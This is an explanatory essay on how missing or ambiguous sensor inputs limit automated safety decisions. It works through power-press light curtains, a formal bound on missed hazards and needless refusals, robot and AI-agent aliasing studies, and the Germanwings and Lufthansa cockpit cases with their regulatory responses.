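# How missing sensors limit the safety of automated decisions

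## What a system can and cannot tell from its inputs

Autopilots, airbag controllers, driverless cars and other automated systems, including software agents, act on inputs. An input is anything a system receives and can use in a decision, such as a sensor reading, a message, a file or a person's answer to a question. If two situations produce the same inputs but call for opposite actions, the system will act wrongly in at least one of them, even with better software.

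Several fields identified this limit independently. Control theorists study it as observability, computer scientists who work on distributed systems speak of indistinguishable states, and machine learning researchers usually call it aliasing. In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) used "perceptual aliasing" to describe how a learning agent's internal representation can merge different situations in the world. In 2026, researchers working on robots and AI agents returned to the subject, and some quantified the limit exactly.

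### A press and a hand

In a mechanical power press, a heavy slide comes down on a die to stamp sheets of metal that a worker feeds in by hand. The press may close only if no hand is inside.

The state is the set of facts about the press and its surroundings that determine which actions are safe, whether or not anything senses them. The most important fact here is whether a hand is between the dies. Sensors turn part of the state into inputs, and the control circuit uses them to decide whether to close the press or keep it open. The resulting action changes the state as the slide moves and the worker reaches for the next sheet, and the cycle repeats.

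Many presses have a light curtain, a row of parallel beams across the front opening, and the slide stops when something breaks a beam. The curtain's sensor coverage is the set of facts it responds to across the places, times and conditions in which the press works. It covers hands that come through the front. Its sensing modality, the kind of physical signal it uses, is light. A floor mat that stops the machine under a worker's weight uses a different modality. A second curtain behind the first would give redundancy, which means having two inputs that report the same fact, so a fault in one shows up as a disagreement between them. All of this holds within an operating domain, the conditions for which the designers built the press, such as one trained operator and sheets below a certain size.

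The control circuit can make two kinds of error. It can permit a stroke with a hand inside, which is a missed hazard, or block a stroke when the dies are clear, which is a needless refusal. Needless refusals can lead to missed hazards, because workers may override a safeguard that interferes with the job, as the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) warns in *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations*. When the circuit cannot establish that closing is safe, it needs a fallback action, which on a press is to release the clutch and apply the brake.

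An input also has to arrive in time. OSHA's federal rule, *Mechanical power presses*, requires the distance between the curtain and the dies to exceed the press's stopping time multiplied by 63 inches per second, a standard hand speed. If the press takes a quarter of a second to stop, the curtain must be more than 15.75 inches away. At a shorter distance, the curtain would detect the hand correctly, but a hand moving at that speed could reach the dies before the slide stopped. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) call the equivalent problem in robots a prediction gap, where the sensors show the harm once it has happened but give no reliable warning. They distinguish this from an estimation gap, where the sensors do not reveal the danger even while it is present.

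### Five ways an input can be missing

In the simplest case, no sensor detects the relevant fact. If a press's only input is a foot pedal, the control circuit receives the same signal whether or not a hand is between the dies. OSHA requires protection against falling objects and accidental steps on the pedal. That makes a pressed pedal better evidence that somebody wants the press to close, but it still provides no evidence about whether a hand is in the way.

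Often designers measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the fact that matters. A two-hand control lets a press close only while the operator holds down two buttons set well apart. Holding both buttons keeps the operator's own hands out of the die, and the design in effect treats this as a sign that the die is clear. That assumption fails if a second person reaches in, and OSHA lists the fact that the device protects only the operator among its limitations. It also fails if the operator ties one button down. For presses with several operators, the federal rule requires a separate pair of controls for each, but this does not protect anyone without a pair.

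A sensor can also work correctly while the system fails to use its signal. OSHA allows a press to "mute", or bypass, its presence sensor during the upstroke so that the worker can eject and feed parts as the slide moves away. If a wiring or timing fault extended the muting into the downstroke, the sensor would detect a hand under the slide, but the slide would still come down. Testing the sensor alone would not reveal the problem, and new hardware at the die would not fix it, because the fault is in the path from sensor to decision.

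A sensor also cannot detect what is outside its field of view. Inspectors using the light curtain checklist from the International Social Security Association (ISSA) check whether anyone can get past the beams by reaching over, under or around them, or by stepping behind them. A light curtain cannot detect a person who has stepped through and is standing between it and the die, because that person breaks no beam. Part of OSHA's solution is to require mechanical guards that close every way into the danger area that the sensor does not cover.

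Finally, a sensor may cover the right place but fail to provide the needed information under some conditions. The same checklist covers whether reflective surfaces and other devices of the same type are far enough away. A shiny panel beside the opening can reflect light around a hand, so that the receiver registers an unbroken beam. A late message from the sensor can also report that the die is clear when it no longer is. These gaps are hard to find because the sensor works well on most days. Adding a different type of sensor often closes them when a second copy of the same sensor would not, since glare that disrupts a light beam does not affect a floor mat.

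The five categories overlap in practice. The helper's hand at a two-hand press, for example, involves both a bad proxy and a fact that no sensor detects. Sorting cases into categories is still useful because different categories call for different repairs.

### Information that arrives and is misjudged

If the press has a camera and the software mistakes a gloved hand for a scrap of leather, the software has misclassified information it received. The picture with the glove differs from the picture of an empty die, so a better classifier, or an attentive person looking at the same frame, could get it right. A practical test is whether anyone with unlimited time and skill could tell the two situations apart from their recorded inputs. Better software can help if someone could, but not if the recordings are identical.

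It is harder to determine what a modern robot can tell from its inputs, because information passes through several stages before it reaches a decision. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies a safety filter that vets a robot's planned moves. The filter reads a compressed summary of the camera image, made by a neural network called the encoder. If the encoder drops the detail that separates a safe state from a dangerous one, the filter can't tell them apart, and no improvement to the filter will bring the detail back. A second encoder that reads the original image may recover it, but not if the two states produce the same image, because every encoder would then give them the same summary. Whether an input is missing therefore depends on which stage is being examined, so an engineer has to check each one.

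*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses the term "state aliasing" for cases where a system's internal state fails to distinguish different physical situations. It gives three possible causes: the observation was insufficient, the model lost a critical feature in compression, or the system did not use its history properly. Aliasing is harmless when the merged situations call for the same action, as when they differ only in the colour of a worker's shirt.

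Outside constructed examples, it takes some work to show whether the inputs lack the necessary information or the system discards it. *IntentVLA* (2026) introduces AliasBench, a set of robot tasks with moments at which nearly identical camera images call for different next moves. The paper used a large vision model's encodings to find the closest matches for images from those moments. On average, 49.7% of the matches belonged to a different next move, and the figure was 51.3% with a second vision model. This agreement suggests that the ambiguity is in the images, but both models could be discarding the same small detail.

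### The two-situation limit

So far the two situations have looked either identical or different. Real sensors fall in between, and Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that covers the whole range. Take an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another, such as closing the press when the die is empty and when it holds a hand. Write m for the missed-hazard rate, the share of occasions with a hand inside on which the press closes anyway. Write r for the needless-refusal rate, the share of occasions with an empty die on which the press stays open. Then

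m + r + d ≥ 1

where d is the statistical distance between the inputs that the two states produce. To find d, consider every possible reading and every set of readings, and look for the set whose probability differs most between the two states. That largest difference, which statisticians call the total variation distance, is d. It is 0 when the two states produce the same readings equally often, and 1 when no reading can come from both.

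Whatever rule the control circuit follows, whether the press closes depends only on the circuit's inputs and any random draw made inside the circuit. By the definition of d, the probability of closing can therefore be at most d higher with an empty die than with a hand inside. The press closes on an empty die with probability 1 − r and on a hand with probability m, so 1 − r − m is at most d. Rearranging this proves the inequality.

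The argument does not depend on the kind of sensor, the kind of software or the shape of the noise. Wan and colleagues state it for a gate that approves a set of actions, from which any planner behind the gate may choose. When closing is the only action in question, their version reduces to the one here. They credit the zero-distance case to work by Lin and Wonham and others in the late 1980s. *Removable Defects* (2026) states the same inequality in terms of a detector. The rate at which the detector lets safe cases through and the rate at which it commits fatal misses differ by at most the distance, so the two rates are equal when the views are identical.

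With no hand sensor, d is 0 and the two error rates sum to at least 1. The press can close every time (m = 1, r = 0), never close (m = 0, r = 1), or close at random. A sensor that reports "hand" 95% of the time when a hand is there and 10% of the time when it is not raises the distance d to 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, so the error rates sum to at least 0.15. If the press stays open when the sensor reports "hand" and closes otherwise, it misses 5% of hands and refuses 10% of safe strokes, which is the minimum total error.

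A second sensor of the same kind, with independent errors, raises the distance to 0.8925. The table gives what some simple rules achieve.

| Inputs | Distance | Least sum of errors | Rule for staying open | Missed hazards | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hand sensor | 0 | 1 | Coin toss | 50% | 50% |
| One sensor | 0.85 | 0.15 | It reports "hand" | 5% | 10% |
| Two sensors that always agree | 0.85 | 0.15 | They report "hand" | 5% | 10% |
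| Two independent sensors | 0.89 | 0.11 | Both report "hand" | 9.75% | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.89 | 0.11 | Either reports "hand" | 0.25% | 19% |
| Three independent sensors | 0.96 | 0.04 | At least two report "hand" | 0.7% | 2.8% |

A second sensor is well worth buying for a press, even though it lowers the sum of the missed-hazard and needless-refusal rates only from 0.15 to 0.11. That sum gives a crushed hand the same weight as a lost stroke, which no designer does. With one sensor, the only way to cut missed hazards from 5% to 1% is to refuse many strokes even when the sensor reports nothing, which raises needless refusals from 10% to 82%. With two independent sensors and a rule that either can stop the press, missed hazards fall to 0.25% and needless refusals rise to only 19%. This rule does not minimize the sum, but most people would want it on a machine they had to feed.

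Both rates are conditional on whether a hazard is present. If a press makes 10,000 strokes a day and a hand is inside on ten of them, a 5% missed-hazard rate means about one injury every two days. Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure of safety when the dangerous state is rare. A press with no sensor that always closes would be correct on 99.9% of these strokes, but it would close on a hand ten times a day.

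It also matters why a sensor misses 5% of hands. If the misses are random flicker, a second sensor catches most of them. But a sensor would also average 95% if it detected every hand that came from the front and none that came from the side, and one hand in twenty came from the side. Its readings for a hand at the side would match those for an empty press, so the distance between them would be 0. Adding more sensors that face the front would protect against one breaking down, but the distance for a hand at the side would still be 0.

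An engineer can use recorded data to estimate what share of safe actions a system must refuse in order to miss no hazards. Mootz and colleagues sort logged actions into groups that the system treats alike, then count the share of safe actions whose group also contains a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least that share of safe actions to block every logged dangerous action. If 190 of 1,000 safe actions fall in such mixed groups, the filter must refuse at least 19% of the safe actions.

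### What software, memory and probing can change

The proof covers every way of going from inputs to a decision, so it also covers larger models. Training data can teach a system which readings tend to go with which state, and so bring its errors down towards the limit, but it cannot lower the limit. A learned system can appear to beat the limit by using an input its designers had but overlooked, such as a faint change in motor current when something soft lies in the die. In that case, the distance between the two states was larger than the designers thought.

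*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model reads a log of 60 events. In each log, three teams change, undo and restore one shared setting, and the model has to name the version now in force. The model solved all 40 tasks when the last event was visible. When that event was hidden, three different histories produced the same text, so a guess had a one in three chance of being right. The model then scored 12, 17 and 14 out of 40 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Splitting the work between a planner and a checker gave 13, and a majority vote over five samples gave 13 of 39. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40. Heng built the tasks so that nothing could reliably beat chance without that fact, so the models' behavior is more informative than their scores. The main model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between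 0.35 and 0.45, so its output reflected the missing information. In a repeat with 80 new tasks on two Claude models, the smaller one, Haiku 5.5, named the version from before the hidden event in 76 cases, as if that event had changed nothing.

Two situations that look alike now may have looked different a minute ago, and a system that keeps the earlier reading can use it to help tell them apart. *Remember What Changes the Odds* (2026) describes a robot arm beside a button. The camera image may be the same before the press, after a failed press and after a successful one, but the robot should press in the first case, retry in the second and move on in the third. *UniMem* (2026) calls this perceptual aliasing, which it defines as near-identical observations that require different actions depending on the task's history. In real-robot tests of this kind, including a shell game, *MemoryVAM* (2026)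 reports average success of 78% across five settings for a robot with memory. A comparison robot without memory failed badly whenever the image did not show how far the task had got. Roughly one attempt in five still failed with memory, since a system that has the earlier input must also use it well.

Presses use a very simple form of memory. When a worker steps on a presence-sensing mat, the machine stops, and it stays stopped until someone resets it manually, even if the worker has stepped off the mat and is now near the die. OSHA requires the reset switch to be outside the protected zone. But memory can also mislead a system. Wang and colleagues point out that a stored belief about an object's location can become outdated when the world changes and no new observation corrects it.

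A system can sometimes take an action to find out what its inputs don't show. A press, for example, could first lower a light ring around the die with harmless force. If the ring reaches the bottom, nothing is in the way. OSHA describes a similar device, the probe detection device or ring guard, on riveters, staplers and spot welders. It ranks the device as a secondary safeguard because it does not keep the operator's hand out. A probe helps only if its result differs between the two states the system needs to distinguish. In Heng's experiment, a search tool that could read the hidden event raised the score to 40 of 40, while a similar tool that could not read it left the score at 13.

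Wan and colleagues extend their limit to systems that choose their own probes. The limit then depends on the distance achieved by the best possible probing strategy. For a standard model in which readings depend linearly on the state and have Gaussian noise, they show that this distance is at most half the signal-to-noise ratio of the best single probe times the square root of the number of probes. If the best probe shifts the reading by a tenth of the typical noise, the distance is at most 0.25 with 25 probes and 0.5 with 100. Even with 100 probes, the error rates still sum to at least 0.5. If no available probe responds to the difference, the distance remains 0 however many probes the system uses.

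### Three ways out

A system with poor inputs may still be able to operate safely, but it cannot settle the question at the moment of action if its inputs do not contain the answer. Wan and colleagues list three things a designer can do instead.

One way to compensate for a missing sensor is to rule out the dangerous state by design, so that the system never has to detect it. OSHA exempts a press from guards and sensors when the opening at the die is a quarter of an inch or less, because fingers do not fit. A fixed guard keeps fingers out of a larger opening. In both cases, the control circuit still cannot distinguish a hand from an empty die.

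Another option is to take only actions that are safe in both states. According to Heng, a system can always act validly if and only if, for every input it may receive, all the situations that could produce that input share at least one valid action. If k situations produce the same input and each needs a different action, a system that picks at random succeeds in the worst of them at most one time in k. A press meets this condition because staying open is safe with or without a hand inside. But a press that never closes makes no parts, so it also matters how much work the shared actions allow. Raising the slide is usually safe in both states, which is why OSHA can permit muting on the upstroke, but closing the dies at full force is not.

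The remaining option is to switch to a fallback. Wan and colleagues treat the fallback as a separate mode already shown to be safe, and their argument depends heavily on that assumption. They also note that these three options are exhaustive only when the requirement is strict. A designer who is allowed to accept a small, stated risk can run the press with a missed-hazard rate of 0.25% and take no further measures, as many real systems do.

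A fallback has to be available when the system needs it. Aircraft in flight cannot fall back on stopping, and some presses cannot stop for part of each cycle. On a press with a full-revolution clutch, the slide completes its stroke once the clutch has engaged, and a sensor signal cannot stop it partway. OSHA does not allow presence-sensing devices on such presses. It requires other protection, such as a fixed guard, or two-hand controls placed far enough from the die that the stroke ends before a hand can reach it.

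## Who is in the cockpit: Germanwings 9525 and a Lufthansa flight with no conscious pilot

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf kept the captain locked out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. On 17 February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa A321 had a seizure while alone in the cockpit, and the aircraft flew over Spain for about ten minutes with no conscious pilot at the controls. It later landed safely. Neither aircraft had an input showing who was in the cockpit or what condition they were in.

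### Germanwings 9525

The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight from its data and voice recorders in *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016). The captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24 UTC, with the aircraft cruising at 38,000 feet on autopilot. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The engines went to idle and the aircraft began to descend. Over the next few minutes, he raised the target speed in steps to 350 knots, the highest a crew can select. The aircraft hit the ground at 9:41:06.

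The autopilot received a valid target altitude, target speed and descent mode, but no information about why the aircraft should descend or who had turned the knob. A pilot who dialled in 100 feet by mistake would have given it the same input. Earlier that morning, on the way to Barcelona, the co-pilot had set 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit, during a descent that air traffic control had ordered. These settings did not change the flight path because of the autopilot mode in use at the time. The BEA thinks they may have been a rehearsal.

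The terrain warning system did detect the danger, and it sounded "Terrain, Terrain, Pull Up, Pull Up" from 25 seconds before impact until the end. But on this aircraft it could only warn, and the only person in the cockpit was the one causing the descent. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout.

The aircraft was transmitting its selected altitude and French radars could receive it, but in March 2015 air traffic controllers' screens did not yet show it. The Marseille control centre first queried the flight almost three minutes into the descent, when it was down to 30,000 feet. The centre called eleven times in all, and French air defence called three times. Showing the selected altitude on screen would have alerted the controllers earlier, although they could not have stopped the descent from the ground. Cockpit microphones picked up the co-pilot's breathing until seven seconds before impact,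 but the sound went only to a recorder.

The most useful information about the co-pilot was in his medical records. Two weeks before the crash, a private physician had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. The airline never received three of his sick notes, including one that covered the day of the crash, and no doctor told an aviation authority. The safety system relied on pilots to report that they were unfit. The BEA points out that mental illness can impair the judgement needed to make such a report, and this pilot also stood to lose his income and career. Most of the BEA's eleven recommendations address these failures to report, through closer medical follow-up, clearer rules on confidentiality and better protection for pilots who lose their licence.

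### The lock on the door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that resist gunfire and forced entry. To request access on the Germanwings A320, a person outside entered a normal code on a keypad, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The pilots could check a camera picture of the area outside and unlock the door by holding a switch at UNLOCK. If they did nothing, the door stayed shut.

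A second code was for cases where the crew might have collapsed. It sounded the buzzer for 15 seconds, and if nobody touched the switch in that time, the door unlocked for five seconds. But a pilot could move the switch to LOCK at any point, which kept the door shut and disabled the keypad for five minutes. Each time a pilot selected LOCK again, another five minutes began.

The lock therefore used fifteen seconds without a response as a proxy for an incapacitated crew, and a switch moved to LOCK as a proxy for a fit pilot keeping out an attacker. These signals distinguish a conscious pilot from an unconscious one, but not a pilot who is defending the cockpit from one who has shut out a colleague. Both of those situations consist of a request at the keypad and a switch at LOCK, yet the door should stay shut in the first and open in the second. By the two-situation limit, if the door never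 opens to a hijacker in the first situation, it never opens to the captain in the second.

The Germanwings voice recorder picked up one short buzz about four minutes after the captain left. It then recorded four interphone calls, knocking and, in the last two minutes, violent blows on the door. The 15-second emergency buzzer never sounded. The BEA could not identify the click of the door-lock switch among the cockpit noises, but concluded that the co-pilot had kept the door locked.

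The investigators considered doors that would let a crew member in against the wishes of the person inside. A fingerprint reader or a key carried by the departing pilot would add an input about who is outside, but either would also give a hijacker a reason to seize a pilot on the way to the lavatory. They also considered moving the armoured door back so that the lavatory sits inside the secure area. This would remove the dangerous state, because a pilot could use the lavatory without passing through the locked door, but passengers would lose a lavatory. The BEA recommended none of these changes because it judged hijacking the greater threat. It wrote, "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides."

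### The Lufthansa flight

In the 2024 case, the captain left the cockpit at 10:31:30 UTC after an ordinary conversation about the weather, according to *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024) by CIAIAC, Spain's accident investigators. Thirty-six seconds after the door closed, the voice recorder picked up sounds of a sudden and severe incapacitation. The co-pilot had a seizure disorder that neither he nor his medical examiners knew about. Spain's aviation medical service told the investigators that an examination could not have found it before the first symptoms.

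Over the next 46 seconds, the co-pilot's involuntary movements switched off one of the aircraft's seven flight control computers, changed the weather radar setting and pushed the right rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons. The aircraft rolled by five degrees and the autopilot corrected it. According to CIAIAC, a force of between 450 and 500 newtons moves the pedal far enough from its trimmed position to disconnect the autopilot. The co-pilot's push was in that range, so the passengers were fortunate that the autopilot stayed on. The investigators found three other European cases since 2019 in which a pilot collapsed onto the controls, and in two of them the autopilot disconnected. Both pilots were in the cockpit each time, and the healthy one took over.

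The aircraft's computers registered several of these movements and issued a caution, a warning and an instruction to stop moving the rudder to a man who could not respond. A controller called three times from 10:34 and got no answer. The controller then heard another Lufthansa flight check in with the next sector, mistook it for the silent one and stopped worrying.

The captain came back about eight minutes after leaving. He tried the normal code up to five times, a flight attendant called on the interphone, and at 10:41:52 he entered the emergency code. The co-pilot had recovered enough to open the door by hand before the timer ran out, and the captain entered at 10:42:04. He found the co-pilot pale, sweating and moving strangely, and diverted to Madrid.

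The aeronautical engineer Dieter Scholz, who annotated a copy of the CIAIAC report, points out that the radar switch the co-pilot knocked is close to the door switch. An accidental push to LOCK would have made a seizure look like a deliberate refusal. If the door had the same five-minute timer as the Germanwings aircraft, a lock set in the first minute would have expired before the captain came back, but one set a few minutes later would have kept him out.

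### What other inputs could tell apart

Engineers could add several inputs to a cockpit. The table shows what each would report in five situations during cruise. "Intruder" means someone alone at the controls who is not one of the pilots.

| Input | Two fit pilots | One fit pilot | One unconscious pilot | One hostile pilot | Intruder | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door switch | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | None |
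| Seat pressure | Two seats | One seat | One seat | One seat | One seat | Two pilots from each of the others |
| People-counting camera | Two | One | One | One | One | Two pilots from each of the others |
| Control activity | Occasional | Occasional | None or erratic | Occasional | Occasional | Unconscious pilot from the others, unreliably |
| Prompts that need an answer | Answered | Answered | Unanswered | Answered, unless the pilot chooses not to | Probably answered | Unconscious pilot from anyone who answers |
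| Pulse, from a wristband | Two | One | One, perhaps abnormal | One | None, unless the intruder takes a wristband | Two pilots from the others; intruder from a lone pilot, until the intruder takes a wristband |

A system cannot count the people in a cockpit from a door switch alone, because the switch gives the same signal whether someone enters or leaves. The Germanwings recorder shows that the door opened and closed three times during that flight. A flight attendant came in, the attendant left, and later the captain left. The number of people inside went from two to three, back to two, and then to one.

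Control activity can be a misleading sign of whether a pilot is conscious. A fit pilot in cruise may touch no controls for several minutes, whereas the Lufthansa co-pilot operated at least four during his seizure. Pulse is also a poor guide, since the heart usually keeps beating through a seizure and speeds up under ordinary stress.

Prompts work better for this purpose. If the cockpit system had prompted a lone pilot to press a button once a minute and sounded an alarm in the cabin when the pilot didn't respond, the Lufthansa crew would have known about the seizure within a minute or two instead of ten. Pilots who are busy on the radio would regularly set off needless alarms. A people-counting camera could reduce these alarms by switching the prompts on only when one person is left in the cockpit.

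Together, a camera and prompts sort the five situations into three groups: two people, one person who answers, and one person who does not. A fingerprint check could then pick out the intruder. The fit pilot and the hostile pilot would still look the same, because both are licensed, awake, alone and able to press a button. The inputs begin to differ only when the hostile pilot does something, such as selecting an altitude of 100 feet while over the Alps, and by then a system would have to judge the command instead of the person.

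### Cameras and privacy

The Germanwings A320 already had three door cameras. All of them filmed the cabin side and sent pictures to screens in front of the pilots. Designers had assumed that the threat would come from outside the cockpit.

Pilots' unions have long resisted cameras that film pilots in the cockpit. In 2000 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked for video recorders in airliner cockpits to help it investigate accidents, and the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, opposed them. Pilots fear that footage of a crew's last minutes will leak to the press, and that airlines will use recordings of ordinary flights to discipline them. They also argue that video is easy to misinterpret and that better data recorders would give investigators more information.

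Supporters of cockpit video reply that cockpits already record two hours of everything the pilots say, and that US law forbids the NTSB from publishing cockpit voice or video recordings. International standards also let designers frame the picture to leave out the heads and shoulders of seated pilots. This helps protect privacy but removes the part of the picture that would best show whether a pilot is conscious.

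A camera that only counts people could discard each image immediately and pass on just the number, which would address much of the concern about leaks. Pilots would still have to trust that nobody would later turn on image storage. A headcount also cannot distinguish a lone fit pilot from a lone unconscious one, so the case for the camera depends on what other checks accompany it. Prompts that pilots must respond to could provide most of the benefit without taking pictures.

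### A second person in place of a sensor

Aviation's main response came on 27 March 2015, three days after the crash, when the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot leaves, a flight attendant usually comes in. The attendant can see a pilot slump, call for help and open the door from the inside, so the rule provides both a missing input and a way to act on it. The BEA adds that another person's presence might interrupt the narrowed, all-or-nothing thinking common in people who are about to kill themselves.

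Some airlines already had such a rule and others adopted it quickly, but CIAIAC reports that a few were "fiercely against" it. They argued that it created more security risk than it removed. The rule puts another person within reach of the controls, whom the airline may have screened less closely than a pilot. It also takes an attendant out of the cabin and can lengthen the time the door stands open. A German government task force concluded in November 2015 that the rule made flying safer and that airlines could offset the added risks. The pilots' and flight attendants' unions on that task force suggested abolishing the rule.

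EASA relaxed its advice in July 2016 and left the decision to each airline's own risk assessment. Lufthansa had required two people in the cockpit, but dropped this after deciding that the rule did not make its flights safer. The co-pilot who had the seizure in 2024 was therefore alone. CIAIAC concluded that a second person could have recognised the problem quickly, raised the alarm and let the captain in. It recommended that EASA tell airlines about the incident so that they could reconsider the risk of leaving one pilot alone.

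EASA's bulletin *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, issued on 18 May 2026, again recommends having two people in the cockpit at all times. The second person should operate the door, stay out of the pilots' seats unless qualified as a pilot, and be trained in what to do if the pilot collapses. EASA wants this person to be a flight attendant with more than 12 months at the airline, but not the senior attendant, who should stay with the passengers. The advice is not binding. National authorities may accept a different arrangement if the airline can show it is equally safe, and the recommendation does not cover flights with fewer than two cabin crew or cockpits without a spare seat.

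EASA answers the security objection by citing the experience of the United States, China and Japan, which require two people in the cockpit, and of European airlines that kept the rule voluntarily. It says this experience points to no new risks that outweigh the risk of leaving one pilot alone. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because attacks by authorised attendants would be so rare that we would expect many years without one, with or without the rule. The same is true of pilot suicide.

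More data supports the medical argument. CIAIAC found 287 reports of pilot incapacitation in the European database between 2019 and October 2024. In most of these, the pilot could still warn a colleague, but a few pilots collapsed without warning. The BEA searched for deliberate crashes and other events in which a crew member's mental state may have endangered a flight, and found only 12 since 1980. EASA said in 2026 that it aims to stop a collapse from leading to a loss of control. For that purpose, an attendant who can reach the door handle is a good substitute for a sensor.

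Against a hostile pilot, the second person is much less reliable. The BEA's list includes a 1994 Royal Air Maroc flight on which the captain deliberately dived the aircraft and the co-pilot beside him could not stop him. The crash killed 44 people. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain returned to the cockpit and pulled on his controls while the relief co-pilot kept pushing the nose down. That crash killed 217 people, and investigators never established the co-pilot's reasons.

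A more recent case shows both the weakness and the value of having a second person in the cockpit. On 30 September 2026, a flydubai aircraft travelling from Dubai to Tel Aviv plunged from above 30,000 feet. *A pilot brawl, then a rapid descent* (Cornwell and Obeid, 2026) reported that day that, according to Israeli officials, the co-pilot had stabbed the captain in an attempt to crash the plane. The airline said the reasons were still unknown. An Israeli government spokesman quoted in Legit.ng's *Breakdown of how Flydubai co-pilot tries to crash Israel flight* (2026) said the wounded captain released the door from the cockpit floor. Passengers and a crew member overpowered the co-pilot, and two relief pilots who happened to be on board landed the plane in Saudi Arabia. A people-counting camera would have reported two pilots in the cockpit when the attack began. The flight seems to have been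 saved because one of them could still reach the door release.

### An aircraft that refuses to hit the ground

If no input reveals the pilot's intent, designers can look for an action that is right whatever that intent is. This is one of the three ways out of the two-situation limit. For example, pulling up before a mountain is safe whether the pilot is distracted, unconscious or hostile. A system that does this needs data on where the aircraft and the ground are, but not on who is flying.

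Some military jets already have one, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which combines the aircraft's GPS position with a digital terrain map. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system scans the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position and starts a recovery at the last instant before a collision becomes unavoidable. The Air Force put it on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019.

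Auto GCAS addresses a common danger in fighters. Pilots can pass out when sharp turns drain blood from the brain, or lose track of which way is up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controllable aircraft being flown into the ground. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin, its manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of those pilots, a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and so could not have sent any message. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes in the F-16. The saves are actual events, but the 98% is a developer's estimate.

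Pilots could object that the system might take over when they are flying low on purpose. Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter command, describes a requirement that it activate only when a collision would otherwise occur. Waiting until the last instant keeps needless interventions rare, and a fighter can wait that long because it can pull up very hard. An airliner cannot pull up nearly as sharply, so its system would have to intervene earlier, and a larger share of its interventions would be needless.

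A system that blocks suicidal descents would also have to allow landings. It could distinguish a landing from a crash fairly well at a known airport with the wheels down, but less well when a crew with a fire on board has to land in a field. That emergency landing and a suicidal descent could produce much the same inputs, and blocking the landing could kill everyone on board. Jamming and false GPS signals, which already trigger spurious terrain warnings on airliners, would cause more errors.

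But none of these difficulties would have applied to the Germanwings flight. The aircraft was flying fast over mountains, far from any runway on its route, and its existing equipment detected the terrain 25 seconds before impact. Terrain warnings are meant to give a crew time to climb away, so an automatic pull-up triggered by the same warning would have had a reasonable chance of working. A simpler check could have rejected the 100-foot altitude setting ten minutes earlier.

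The harder problem is that the co-pilot could have overridden such a system. F-16 pilots can override Auto GCAS, which suits a system meant to protect pilots who want to live, but a hostile airline pilot would use the same override. If designers removed it, the pilot could still disconnect power to the system or stop the engines, as somebody did during the EgyptAir descent. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, argued in 2015 that preventing a deliberate crash would therefore mean locking people out of the controls altogether.

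Lin's argument is strong if the goal is to stop every determined pilot. It is weaker as an argument against partial limits, which Airbus airliners have had for decades. In normal operation, their software prevents the plane from banking beyond a set angle, however hard the pilot pushes the stick. A limit on flying into terrain would prevent the easiest kind of deliberate crash, though not harder ones. It would also protect planes whose crews are unconscious, which is more common than a deliberate crash.

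Each limit that pilots cannot override takes away their chance to correct the software when its inputs are wrong. Wrong inputs can be dangerous even when pilots do have an override. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Even if software turns an airliner away from a mountain when the pilot at the controls is hostile or unconscious, the plane still has to land before it runs out of fuel.

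## Whether the operator is able to act: emergency autoland, single-pilot cruise and driver monitoring

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells Emergency Autoland, a system that can land a small plane after its pilot collapses. Before taking over, the system needs evidence that the pilot can no longer fly. Airliner manufacturers that want to let one pilot sleep while the other flies need similar evidence about the pilot at the controls. Carmakers need it about drivers who supervise cars that steer themselves.

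No sensor directly measures whether a person is able to act, so designers use proxies, most commonly a lack of response. The system waits for the person to touch a control, displays a prompt if they don't, and assumes they are incapacitated if there is still no response. But an alert pilot may ignore a prompt while dealing with an emergency, and an incapacitated one may still press controls, as the Lufthansa co-pilot did during his seizure. A monitor can therefore leave control with someone who is incapacitated, or take it from someone who is still able to act. Waiting longer for a response makes false takeovers rarer, but it also lengthens the time with nobody in control when the person is incapacitated.

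### How Autoland decides to take over

Autoland needs no proxy when a pilot or passenger presses its button, because a person has already judged that the pilot needs help. It can also start by itself, and Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, lists three triggers for this: a long period of pilot inactivity, unstable flight and a loss of cabin pressure.

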